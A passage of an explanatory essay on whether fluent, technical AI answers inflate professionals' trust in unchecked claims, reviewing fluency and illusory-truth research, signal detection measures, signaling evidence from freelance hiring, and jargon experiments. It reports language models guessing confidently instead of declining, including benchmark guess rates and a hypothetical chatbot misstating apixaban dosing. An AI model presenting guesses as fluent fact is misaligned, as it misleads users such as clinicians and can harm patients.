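# How fluent, technical AI answers affect experts' trust in unverified claims

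## What is being claimed, and how misplaced trust is measured

ChatGPT and other chatbots run on language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. Professionals now ask these systems questions from their own fields, and the answers usually come in smooth, orderly prose that uses the field's technical terms, whether or not they are right. Psychologists have long studied how the wording of a statement affects whether people believe it, and researchers on automation have studied when people follow a machine's advice. Both bodies of work bear on the newer question of whether well-worded AI answers lead specialists to accept claims they have not checked.

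In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot when to lower the dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient with atrial fibrillation. In two neat paragraphs, the chatbot correctly gives the usual dose (5 mg twice a day), the reduced dose (2.5 mg twice a day) and the three patient characteristics that matter: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a serum creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. But it also says that any one of the three is enough for the reduced dose, whereas the US label requires two. This false sentence is worded no differently from the true ones around it, and a pharmacist who follows it will give some patients too little of the drug, leaving them at a higher risk of stroke.

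Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite a similar case in law, in which lawyers filed a court brief without knowing that a language model had made up six of its case citations. The episode shows that trained people do accept false output, but it is weak evidence that the wording was the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues say that skilled people can slip when they lack time or have not been taught where a model is likely to fail.

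### Three claims in one

The idea that good wording inflates experts' trust bundles together three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

One claim is that people judge a statement more likely to be true when it is fluent, meaning that it feels easy to read and take in. Fluency depends on the reader as much as on the text, since a page that one person finds easy may tire another. To test the claim, an experimenter keeps the content fixed, varies the ease of reading and compares readers' ratings of how likely the statement is to be true.

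Another claim is that readers trust an answer more when it uses a field's jargon, or technical vocabulary, beyond the trust they already give it for being fluent. Jargon makes a text harder for outsiders to read, so the loss of fluency counteracts any prestige the terms carry. Insiders know the terms and may even read them faster than a plain paraphrase. We therefore can't assume that results from lay readers apply to experts.

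The remaining claim is that expertise does not fully cancel the effect of wording on expert users. An expert user is someone trained in the field the answer is about, not someone who knows a lot about AI. The claim is fairly weak, since it would hold even if wording swayed pharmacists half as much as it sways lay people. It would be false if experts' judgments stayed the same when the wording changed. The choice of question also matters. A pharmacist may know the two-out-of-three rule by heart or may know only the general pharmacology, and there is no reason to expect wording to matter equally in both cases.

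### Trust and reliance

Trust here means how likely a person thinks an answer is to be right, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance means acting on the answer, as when the pharmacist enters the lower dose. Reliance does not depend on trust alone. Ibrahim and colleagues, who define trust more broadly as a willingness to be vulnerable based on good expectations of others, note that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. A pharmacist with forty orders waiting may act on an answer she thinks is 70% likely to be right, while a colleague with a free afternoon may check one he thinks is 95% likely to be right. Higher ratings for fluent answers therefore do not by themselves show that people would act differently.

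Trust is calibrated when it matches the chance that the answer is right. If a reader is 90% confident in each of a hundred claims, and about ninety of them are true, her trust is calibrated at that level. Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured a related "calibration gap", the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's internal confidence.

### When it is reasonable not to check

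An unverified claim is one that the reader has not checked against anything outside the answer. It may well be true. Nearly everything in the apixaban answer is true, and a pharmacist who accepted the true parts without checking them would have made no factual error. She would not necessarily have been careless either, because professionals routinely accept unchecked statements from textbooks, colleagues and laboratory reports and could not work without doing so.

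Whether to check depends partly on the stakes. In the models of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues review, the decision depends on how likely the person thinks the system is to be right, how likely she thinks she is to be right herself, and the payoffs. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that a claim is false, L the loss from acting on it if it is false, and k the burden of a check that would certainly catch the error. Checking is worthwhile when pL > k, or p > k/L. If a wrong dose is a thousand times as bad as spending two minutes opening the drug label, the pharmacist should look unless she is at least 99.9% sure. For a minor detail in a talk to students, where an error might be ten times as bad as the burden of checking, 90% is enough.

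The difficulty is that the reader does not know p. She has to estimate it, and wording is one of the things she has to go on. Bayes' rule gives the weight that wording deserves:

odds that the claim is true, given fluent wording = prior odds × P(fluent wording | true) / P(fluent wording | false)

For human authors, the ratio on the right may well exceed one, because a person who does not understand anticoagulants will often write about them clumsily. If a language model words its false claims as well as its true ones, the ratio is exactly one, and fluency should not change the reader's estimate. Ibrahim and colleagues write that models can present invented content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. To the extent that this holds, readers have no good reason to trust a model's claim more because it is well worded.

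Stronger models may both write better and be more accurate, so a person who uses many systems could treat style as some evidence of which to trust more. That does not help the pharmacist tell a true sentence from a false one when both come from the same model.

### Measures

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also use "overreliance" for handing over tasks that a person should have kept. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgment, is one common explanation of overreliance. An experimenter who knows which answers are right can count both kinds of error. Both counts are needed because a reader could avoid overreliance by rejecting every answer, or underreliance by accepting every answer, without telling right answers from wrong ones.

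When participants give ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions, researchers can subtract the average rating of false answers from the average rating of true ones. Suppose a rewrite raises the average rating of true answers from 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale, and that of false answers from 40 to 50. The gap is still 30 points, so readers trust both kinds of answer more but are no better at telling them apart. This measure can mislead when true answers are already rated near the top of the scale, because their ratings have little room to rise and the gap can shrink for that reason alone.

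Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates a reader's ability from her readiness to say yes. The theory starts from the assumption that each answer leaves the reader with a stronger or weaker impression of being correct. Impressions from right answers form one bell curve, impressions from wrong answers form another one lower down the scale, and the reader accepts whatever lies above some cut-off. Let H be the share of right answers that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

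d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero for a reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for a reader who is reluctant to accept answers and negative for one who accepts them readily.

A hypothetical reader accepts 75% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. After the answers are reworded without changing their content, she accepts 95% and 55%. The rewording raises z(H) from 0.67 to 1.64 and z(F) from −0.84 to 0.13. Her sensitivity stays at about 1.5, and only her criterion changes. The table compares this with a different reaction to the rewording, in which she also accepts 55% of wrong answers but still accepts only 75% of right ones.

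| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| After the rewrite, readier to accept | 95% | 55% | 1.52 | −0.89 |
| After the rewrite, more confused | 75% | 55% | 0.55 | −0.40 |

From here on, "inflated trust" means that H and F both rise while sensitivity stays the same. The wording has made the reader more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but no better at telling them apart. The confused reader has the same overreliance rate, but the rewrite has made her much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experiment that presents only wrong answers measures only F, so it cannot distinguish inflated trust from confusion.

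The result depends on assuming two bell curves of equal width. The simple difference, H minus F, instead falls from 55 percentage points to 40 in the inflated case, and a researcher who reported only that difference would conclude that the reader had become less discerning.

A lower criterion can also improve the reader's decisions if more than about 64% of answers are right, because she rejects fewer good ones. If nine in ten answers are right, the shift raises her share of correct decisions from 75.5% to 90%. If only half are right, it lowers that share from 77.5% to 70%. These figures treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which they may not be for a drug dose. Any gain would also be due to luck, since the rewrite gave her no information about which answers to believe.

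Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which complicates the traditional ways of measuring overreliance. The apixaban answer, for example, is neither right nor wrong as a whole. An experimenter can avoid this problem by scoring each claim separately, but participants then have to read in a more piecemeal way than they would at work.

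### How often models guess in late 2026

This would matter less if models had stopped giving false answers, or reliably declined to answer when they did not know. Some models now come close to declining reliably, but others do not. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models, runs a factual recall test called AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, on subjects that include health, law, business and software engineering, so the questions are fairly close to what a professional might ask.

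The firm scores guessing separately from knowledge. On the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The denominator includes only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions when it should have declined, not that half of all its answers are false.

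The differences between leading models are large. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next release did worse, with GPT-6.2 Astra guessing at a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. In the early December standings, the lowest rate was still 4%, shared by Argon and by Carbon at a medium effort setting.

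More accurate models do not necessarily have lower guess rates. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, but also had the higher guess rate. The most accurate model in the December standings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, got 79% right and had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. Those figures imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong, so it guessed on roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern in the spring, when The Decoder reported that it had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%, and a guess rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and revised faulty ones, so the drop from 86% to 59% is not evidence of progress of that size.

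Removing easy questions also means that errors are probably rarer in everyday use than on the test. The test involves no human readers, but incident reports give some evidence of what happens when people encounter such errors. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, and counted those that all three classed as cases of people relying on an AI system without adequate checks. The number of such cases has grown as AI has spread, while their share of all reported incidents has stayed steady over the past decade. However, the count covers all kinds of AI systems and depends on what people choose to report.

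Combining the guess rates with the measures above gives a rough estimate of how many wrong answers a reader would believe. If the reader in the worked example asked Claude Fable 5.2 1,000 questions of this difficulty, about 120 of the answers would be wrong. She would believe 24 of them at her original acceptance rate and 66 at her rate after the rewrite. Gemini 4 Carbon, at the high effort setting, would give her about 210 fewer right answers but only about 46 wrong ones. She would believe 9 of those wrong answers before the rewrite and 25 after it.

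## Why text that reads easily seems true

The hypothetical reader in the worked example became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers after they were rewritten. Since the 1970s, psychologists have produced similar but smaller shifts in real people by repeating a statement, printing it in a stronger colour or putting a photograph next to it, without changing its content.

### From ease of reading to belief

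The usual explanation has four steps. A reader takes in a sentence easily, perhaps because she has met it before or because the print is clear. She notices the ease, more as a feeling that the reading is going well than as a thought. She attributes that feeling to the sentence itself. Then, when she judges whether the sentence is true, she counts the ease in its favour.

Mistakes happen mainly at the third step. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, describes people as very sensitive to how easy or difficult something feels but insensitive to the source of that feeling. A text may be hard to read because its argument is muddled, the light is poor or the reader is tired, and these feel much the same. In an experiment by Song and Schwarz, people who read the instructions for an exercise routine in an awkward font expected the exercises to be harder. The effect disappears once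 readers realise that the font is causing the difficulty.

The last step also needs explaining, since ease could just as well suggest that a claim is trivial. According to Schwarz, people judge a claim by asking questions such as whether others believe it, whether it fits what they already know and whether it is consistent. They can answer each question slowly, by looking for facts, or quickly, by feel. The quick method often works. People hear common opinions more often, so those opinions sound familiar. Readers stumble over a claim that contradicts what they know, and a story that contradicts itself is harder to follow.

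Hearing one person repeat an opinion can make it seem more widely shared, as in an experiment by Weaver and colleagues that Schwarz reports. Participants watched a recorded group discussion and estimated what percentage of people shared an opinion from it. Their estimate was 57% if they had heard the opinion once, 72% if three speakers had each voiced it, and 67% if one speaker had voiced it three times. Someone who asks one chatbot the same question three times and gets the same answer is in a similar position, although participants in the experiment weren't judging a machine.

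Easy reading may also keep people from noticing a wrong detail. Most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Song and Schwarz warned participants that some questions might be faulty, then printed this one in either a clear black font or a grey brush script. In the clear font, 88% of participants missed the error, compared with 52% in the script. That difference is surprisingly large for a change of font, so its exact size deserves some caution. But the false rule in the apixaban answer is a similar error, one wrong detail in a sentence where everything else fits.

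### The founding experiments

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, were the first to show that people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants read 60 statements and rated their confidence in the truth or falsity of each one. These were plausible claims about politics, sports, the arts and other subjects that few college students were likely to know. Some appeared in every session and the others only once. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change.

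A warning does not always stop text that reads easily from seeming true. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by Begg and colleagues in which some statements came from a man and others from a woman. The experimenters told participants that everything one of the two said was false. Participants were later more likely to accept that person's statements than new ones. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements had become easier to take in.

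Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect in *The truth about the truth*. Statements were rated as truer at the second encounter than at the first, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. When repeated statements were compared with new ones in the same session, the difference was 0.50. Both effects are medium-sized by the conventions of psychology. The second is probably larger because new statements seem a little less true next to familiar ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) count 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*.

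Repetition makes a statement easier to read, but a person may also remember having seen it and take the second appearance as confirmation. To isolate ease of reading, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed each statement only once and varied how legible it was. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out well against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance.

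The effect of colour was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the effect of repetition. Other ways of making a claim easier to take in also make it seem truer. The example closest to a change of wording is a study of sayings by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, cited by Reber and Unkelbach. People found "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than the same saying with "conjointly" at the end, which spoils the rhyme.

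A claim can seem more believable when the name of the person making it is easy to pronounce. In *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014) told 105 psychology students that international students had supplied some trivia, part of it wrong. Each of 16 claims, such as "Turtles are deaf", appeared with either an easy name (Andrian Babeshko) or a hard one (Yevgeny Dherzhinsky). Students accepted 62% of the true claims and 49% of the false ones with easy names, compared with 54% and 45% with hard names. Applying signal detection formulas to these averages gives a sensitivity of about 0.33 for easy names and 0.23 for hard ones, with criterion values of −0.14 and 0.01. There was no statistical sign that names affected true and false claims differently, so the safest interpretation is that easy names made the students more willing to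 say "true" but no better at telling true from false.

*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, a recent analysis of response times, uses a mathematical model of how people accumulate evidence until they reach a decision. Participants read repeated statements faster and started the decision with a bias towards answering "true". When the analysis included reading time, repetition also seemed to speed up the gathering of evidence for "true". The bias may therefore build up while people are still reading, before they consciously start to judge.

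Most of this work tested lay participants, mainly students and people recruited online, on one-line trivia. The researchers chose claims that participants were unlikely to know, because people who know the answer have less reason to judge a claim by how easily it reads. Newman and colleagues note in their study of names that people rely less on ease when they have other information. A pharmacist reading two paragraphs about anticoagulants usually has such information. The experiments show that ease can affect belief when people lack better evidence, but not how much it affects an expert who has partial knowledge and a longer text.

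### Ease compared with what the reader expected

People notice changes more than steady states, and this seems to apply to ease of reading too. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, who showed participants real words, awkward nonwords such as STOFWUS and easy-to-read nonwords such as HENSION. The real words were the easiest to read, but participants most often mistook the easy-to-read nonwords for words from an earlier list. People expect to read real words easily, but they don't expect this of a nonword like HENSION, and participants seem to have attributed the unexpected ease to having seen it before.

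Experiments with photographs give the clearest evidence that truth judgments work in the same way. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) reports eight experiments with claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". A related photograph, such as a bowl of macadamia nuts, gives no evidence either way but makes the claim easier to picture, whereas an unrelated one, such as a trash can, does not make it easier. In some experiments each participant saw several kinds of item, and in others only one. The table shows the average change in the criterion from claims without a photograph, with the sign reversed so that a positive number means participants were more willing to answer "true". The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

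| What each participant saw | Participants | Related photographs | Unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related, unrelated and no photographs | 628 | 0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| One kind of photograph, mixed with no photographs | 381 | 0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Only one kind of item throughout | 602 | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

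Someone who accepts half of all claims would accept about 56% of them after a shift of 0.16. The photographs had no consistent effect on sensitivity, so this is inflated trust in the sense defined earlier. The effect disappears in the last row, where participants had nothing to compare the photographs with. Noise is not a good explanation for this, even though comparisons between people are noisier than comparisons within one person. The interval for related photographs in that row has an upper limit of 0.07, well below 0.16.

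Repeated or highly legible statements can seem truer when they contrast with other statements. Newman and colleagues cite work by Dechêne and others in which repeated statements did not seem any truer when participants saw only repeated statements. In an experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, highly legible statements seemed truer after a run of less legible ones, but legibility made no difference when it matched that of the preceding statements.

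### Learning what ease means

The effect can also reverse. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two have gone together in their experience. To test this, he first trained participants on statements they could tell were true or false, such as "A day has 24 h" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". One group saw every true statement in high contrast and every false one in low contrast, while another group saw the opposite pairing. Both groups then judged obscure claims, for example about how cactuses reproduce. The first group showed the usual pattern, more often accepting claims that were easy to read, while the second group more often accepted those that were hard to read.

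Participants who had learned that statements in high-contrast, easy-to-read colours tended to be false also became more suspicious of repeated statements. This suggests that people have the same feeling of ease, whatever produces it. But later experiments did not find that the lesson carried over from contrast to repetition, and people's tendency to believe repeated statements may be harder to undo than their tendency to believe legible ones.

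Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, pointed out that Unkelbach's trainees could often answer from knowledge, which makes it hard to tell how much they relied on ease while they learned. Their own participants therefore judged difficult statements, all of them true, and were told after each judgment that it was right or wrong. In the first of five experiments, with 88 students and 56 statements, this feedback taught one group that judging by legibility always worked and the other that it was useless. Across the series, people relied on ease more when it had led them to right answers than when it had misled them. Scholl and colleagues conclude that people adjust how much they rely on the feeling of ease, as well as what they infer from it. The adjustment depended on prompt feedback.

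### If all the text is fluent

If ease of reading affects belief mainly when some claims are easier to read than others, a person who reads only smooth AI prose might stop responding to the smoothness, much as participants who saw a photograph with every claim did not respond to the photographs. Her trust would then depend on how reliable she thinks the model is in general. She might still trust it too much, but the good wording would not be the reason.

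Few professionals read only AI prose, though. A doctor may read a chatbot's summary between a colleague's hurried note and a badly scanned referral letter, which is closer to the mixed conditions in which photographs did have an effect. The contrast could make the summary seem more credible and the colleague's note less credible, even if the note is correct. Similarly, the second row of the table shows that unrelated photographs made claims seem less true than claims without photographs. Nobody in these experiments read AI text, let alone every day, so we don't know how long readers take to get used to fluent answers or whether they keep comparing them with everything else they read.

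### When it makes sense to go by ease

Several psychologists argue that treating ease as a sign of truth is a sensible rule of thumb. Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons why true statements should be easier to process. First, people will see a true statement more often than any particular false alternative, unless a specific error has caught on. For example, the Great Pyramid of Cheops has only one correct present height, which they give as 138.75 metres, but countless possible wrong ones. Second, true statements agree with each other, so each one a reader learns makes the next easier to take in.

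Five experiments with 712 participants in total provide some direct evidence for this link. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false, and correct calculations easier to read than incorrect ones. But when they did not know whether a statement was true, its actual truth made no difference to how easy it seemed. A pharmacist might therefore notice that a sentence is harder to read when it contradicts something she knows, but ease of reading would not help her judge a claim she has to take on trust.

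Reber and Unkelbach's own argument does not require true statements to be easier. They assume, to keep the calculation simple, that meeting a statement makes it fluent to the same degree whether it is true or false. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | fluent) = P(true)

so a fluent statement is more likely true than false as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. They count a cue as reliable if it leads to correct judgments more than half the time, and on that standard the rule passes. But the standard is low. In their illustration, 90% of fluent statements are true and a person accepts 60% of them, which makes her right 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If she accepted every statement, she would be right 90% of the time. All the work is done by the general honesty of what she reads, and the feeling of ease adds no information.

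*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* similarly defends the tendency to believe repeated statements more. In its formal model, this tendency makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth, though it also causes some errors. The defence therefore depends on the source's reliability.

Good prose can do better than that if it is rarer among false claims. Suppose that 80% of the claims a specialist reads are true, and that 90% of the true ones are polished but only 30% of the false ones, as might be the case with human authors. Then

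P(true | polished) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92

A clumsy claim is true with a probability of only about 0.36. In this world the specialist is right to prefer polished claims. Now suppose that the claims come from a language model that polishes 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones:

P(true | polished) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.80

The share of polished claims that are true falls back to the share of all claims that are true. The claims are no less accurate overall, but a specialist who still trusts polished claims as much as she used to believes that about 8% of them are false when the real share is 20%. This can lead her to skip a check she should make. If she needs to be 90% sure of a minor detail in a talk to students, for example, she will think a polished claim is safe to use at about 92%, when the real figure is 80%.

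The same habit could make her too cautious with a better model. If 95% of its claims are true, then 95% of its polished claims are true as well, and her estimate of 92% is slightly too low.

### When good writing stops being costly

In the first of those two worlds, something keeps most false claims from being polished. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling suggests what that might be. He argued that a signal is informative when sending it takes capable people less effort than others, so that only the capable find it worthwhile. Suppose that tailoring a job application to the employer takes a good programmer ten minutes and a poor one an hour, and that the improved chance of getting the job is worth half an hour's work. The good programmer will tailor the application and the poor one won't, so the employer can use it to tell them apart, even if she doesn't care about the application itself.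 If a machine lets both of them tailor it in one minute, both will, and it will no longer help her distinguish them.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found something close to this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one addressed the particular job.

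| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a proposal | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none detected |

Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer reading the job post and writing their proposal scored higher and were more likely to do the job well if hired. They spent under a minute and a half on average, but that was enough to separate applicants. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged a score of 11.88, and among these, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers could not see it and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

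To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then simulated it without the information that written proposals gave employers about workers' ability. Without that information, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information at all, so these figures don't measure actual hiring on the site.

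The result carries over to fluency only to a limited extent, because even before ChatGPT, Galdin and Silbert could not detect that employers paid for general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone, and mentions of relevant skills and experience. Employers did pay for proposals that engaged with the specific job. Evidence that the applicant had read the post and thought about it later lost its value. The parallel in a chatbot's answer is its use of details from the user's question, which would suggest some care if it came from a human adviser.

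Other research on job applications is more mixed. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website and found that access to the AI tool made letters more tailored and brought applicants more callbacks. Letters improved most among people who had written poorly before. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interview invitations, because the gains came in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on excellent letters written by people. Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that the tools can either make everyone look alike or reveal skill more sharply, depending on who benefits from them.

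A language model's answers are a harder case than job applications, because one system produces both the true claims and the false ones, and the user can get a polished false paragraph as easily as a polished true one. Employers on Freelancer.com did start giving proposals less weight. Before ChatGPT, a proposal three points better raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%, compared with about 10% after the site introduced its tool. They may not have adjusted fully, since they still gave proposals some weight when proposals no longer predicted good work, although the evidence that proposals had stopped predicting good work comes from only 1,659 hires.

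Employers could also learn from experience, because a freelancer who sent a fine proposal might then fail to deliver. A pharmacist who accepts the wrong rule for apixaban, however, may never find out. If a patient later has a stroke, nobody can easily trace it to one dose, so the pharmacist misses the feedback that led participants in Scholl's experiments to stop relying on ease of reading.

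## What technical vocabulary adds to an explanation

In some experiments jargon made lay readers more doubtful, as you would expect if people tend to believe text that they can read easily. But in others, lay readers found an explanation more satisfying with jargon than without it, even when the jargon made it harder to follow. Ease of reading can't explain that result, so technical terms must give readers something else.

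In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 lay participants to find out when jargon helps an explanation and why.

### Circular and complete explanations

The first three experiments had more than 700 participants each and used the same three questions: why crystals called wine diamonds form, why some candy gives off sparks when crushed, and why scented candles cause bladder cancer. Each participant read one answer in plain words, one with jargon added to the plain text, and one in which jargon replaced some of the plain words. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 for how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The experiments differed in how much the answers explained.

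In the first experiment, the answers were circular: they only restated what they were supposed to explain. The plain answer about candles was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. Cancer is uncontrolled cell replication, so this answer doesn't explain how candles cause it. To add jargon, Cruz and Lombrozo inserted the words "specifically, changing base excision repair". In the replacement version, the candles cause "base excision repair changes in bladder cells". Base excision repair is one way cells mend damaged DNA, but a reader who doesn't know that learns only the name.

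The complete answers in the third experiment included the intermediate steps. In the one about candles, burning candles release dangerous chemicals, which people ingest. The chemicals attach to genetic material and damage it, and the cells then replicate out of control. The second experiment used minimal answers, which were less detailed. The plain version about candles linked them to cancer only by "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes".

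The table shows how much jargon changed the average rating, compared with the plain version.

| Type of answer | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
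| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular answers more satisfying. Added jargon also made them longer, but length can't be the whole reason, because versions that replaced plain words with jargon were about as long as the plain ones and still gained 0.40 points. Circular answers with added jargon were still less satisfying than complete answers, since the jargon closed less than half of the gap.

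Jargon raised the ratings of the worst explanations but didn't change those of the best, so it narrowed the gap between them. The best explanations had room to rise, since they were rated only a little above the middle of the scale. Photographs and easy names, by contrast, made people more willing to accept both true and false claims. The effect of jargon looks more like confusion than inflated trust, as defined earlier, although the participants were separating good explanations from poor ones, not true claims from false ones.

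A reader can also find an explanation satisfying without trusting it. In these three experiments, jargon made participants more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. A lay reader who likes an explanation that mentions "base excision repair" may therefore still want someone to check it. A specialist may have less reason to ask, since she is the person others would consult.

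### Terms that fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that lay readers can tell when a plain circular answer is missing a piece. When the answer includes a technical term they don't understand, they assume the term stands for the missing piece.

To test this, they asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Adding jargon made circular explanations seem less full of gaps and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80 points, but it did not change satisfaction with complete explanations. In a statistical analysis, the drop in perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the rise in satisfaction.

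Some participants might have learned something from the real terms, so in the next experiment Cruz and Lombrozo invented terms by rearranging the letters of the jargon. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". These meaningless words also made circular explanations more satisfying. The effect appeared again in mock social media posts, where "bensatonicity" replaced "base excision repair". In both experiments, participants perceived fewer gaps, which accounted for essentially all of the increase in satisfaction.

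Each participant in the social media experiment rated only one post, but had first looked at two others, one with jargon and one without, and could compare the rated post with those. It is therefore still unclear whether jargon, unlike the photographs in the previous section, has this effect on readers who have nothing to compare it with.

The statistical analysis also has a weakness. The same people rated the gaps and their satisfaction moments apart, and someone who likes an explanation may report fewer gaps for that reason. Two more experiments were designed to expose the gaps directly.

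In one experiment, 1,026 people rated how satisfying an explanation was, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. For the explanation about candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, which the complete version explained but the circular version did not. Among people who read circular explanations, answering the question reduced the advantage of jargon from about 1.0 point to 0.5. Only half of this change came from lower ratings of the jargon versions, which fell by about 0.2 points, because ratings of the plain versions rose by about as much. Among people who read complete explanations, the effect of jargon on satisfaction did not clearly change.

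In the other experiment, 512 people read four circular explanations, two with jargon and two without, and then explained each phenomenon in their own words. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. That again halved the advantage of jargon, from about 1.1 points to 0.5. However, no group rated the explanations twice without doing the exercise, so some of the change may have come from the second rating. Professionals could also restate an AI answer in their own words before they act on it, but about half of jargon's advantage remained after the exercise in this experiment.

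The people who wrote explanations also predicted how others would rate them. They expected higher ratings after reading jargon, and became less confident once they had tried to write. Cruz and Lombrozo analyzed the explanations of 374 participants who had made a genuine attempt. After reading jargon, these participants used technical terms in only 22% of their explanations. Another 421 people then rated the explanations. They rated those that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those written after a plain text, but their ratings were not clearly higher when the writers had read jargon and left it out.

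Writers who dropped the jargon were also poor judges of their own work. The correlation between their predictions and the ratings they later received was only 0.06 before they wrote and 0.16 afterwards, which is still weak. People underestimated their explanations whether or not they had read jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected jargon to make people overestimate them.

### Terms that mark an expert

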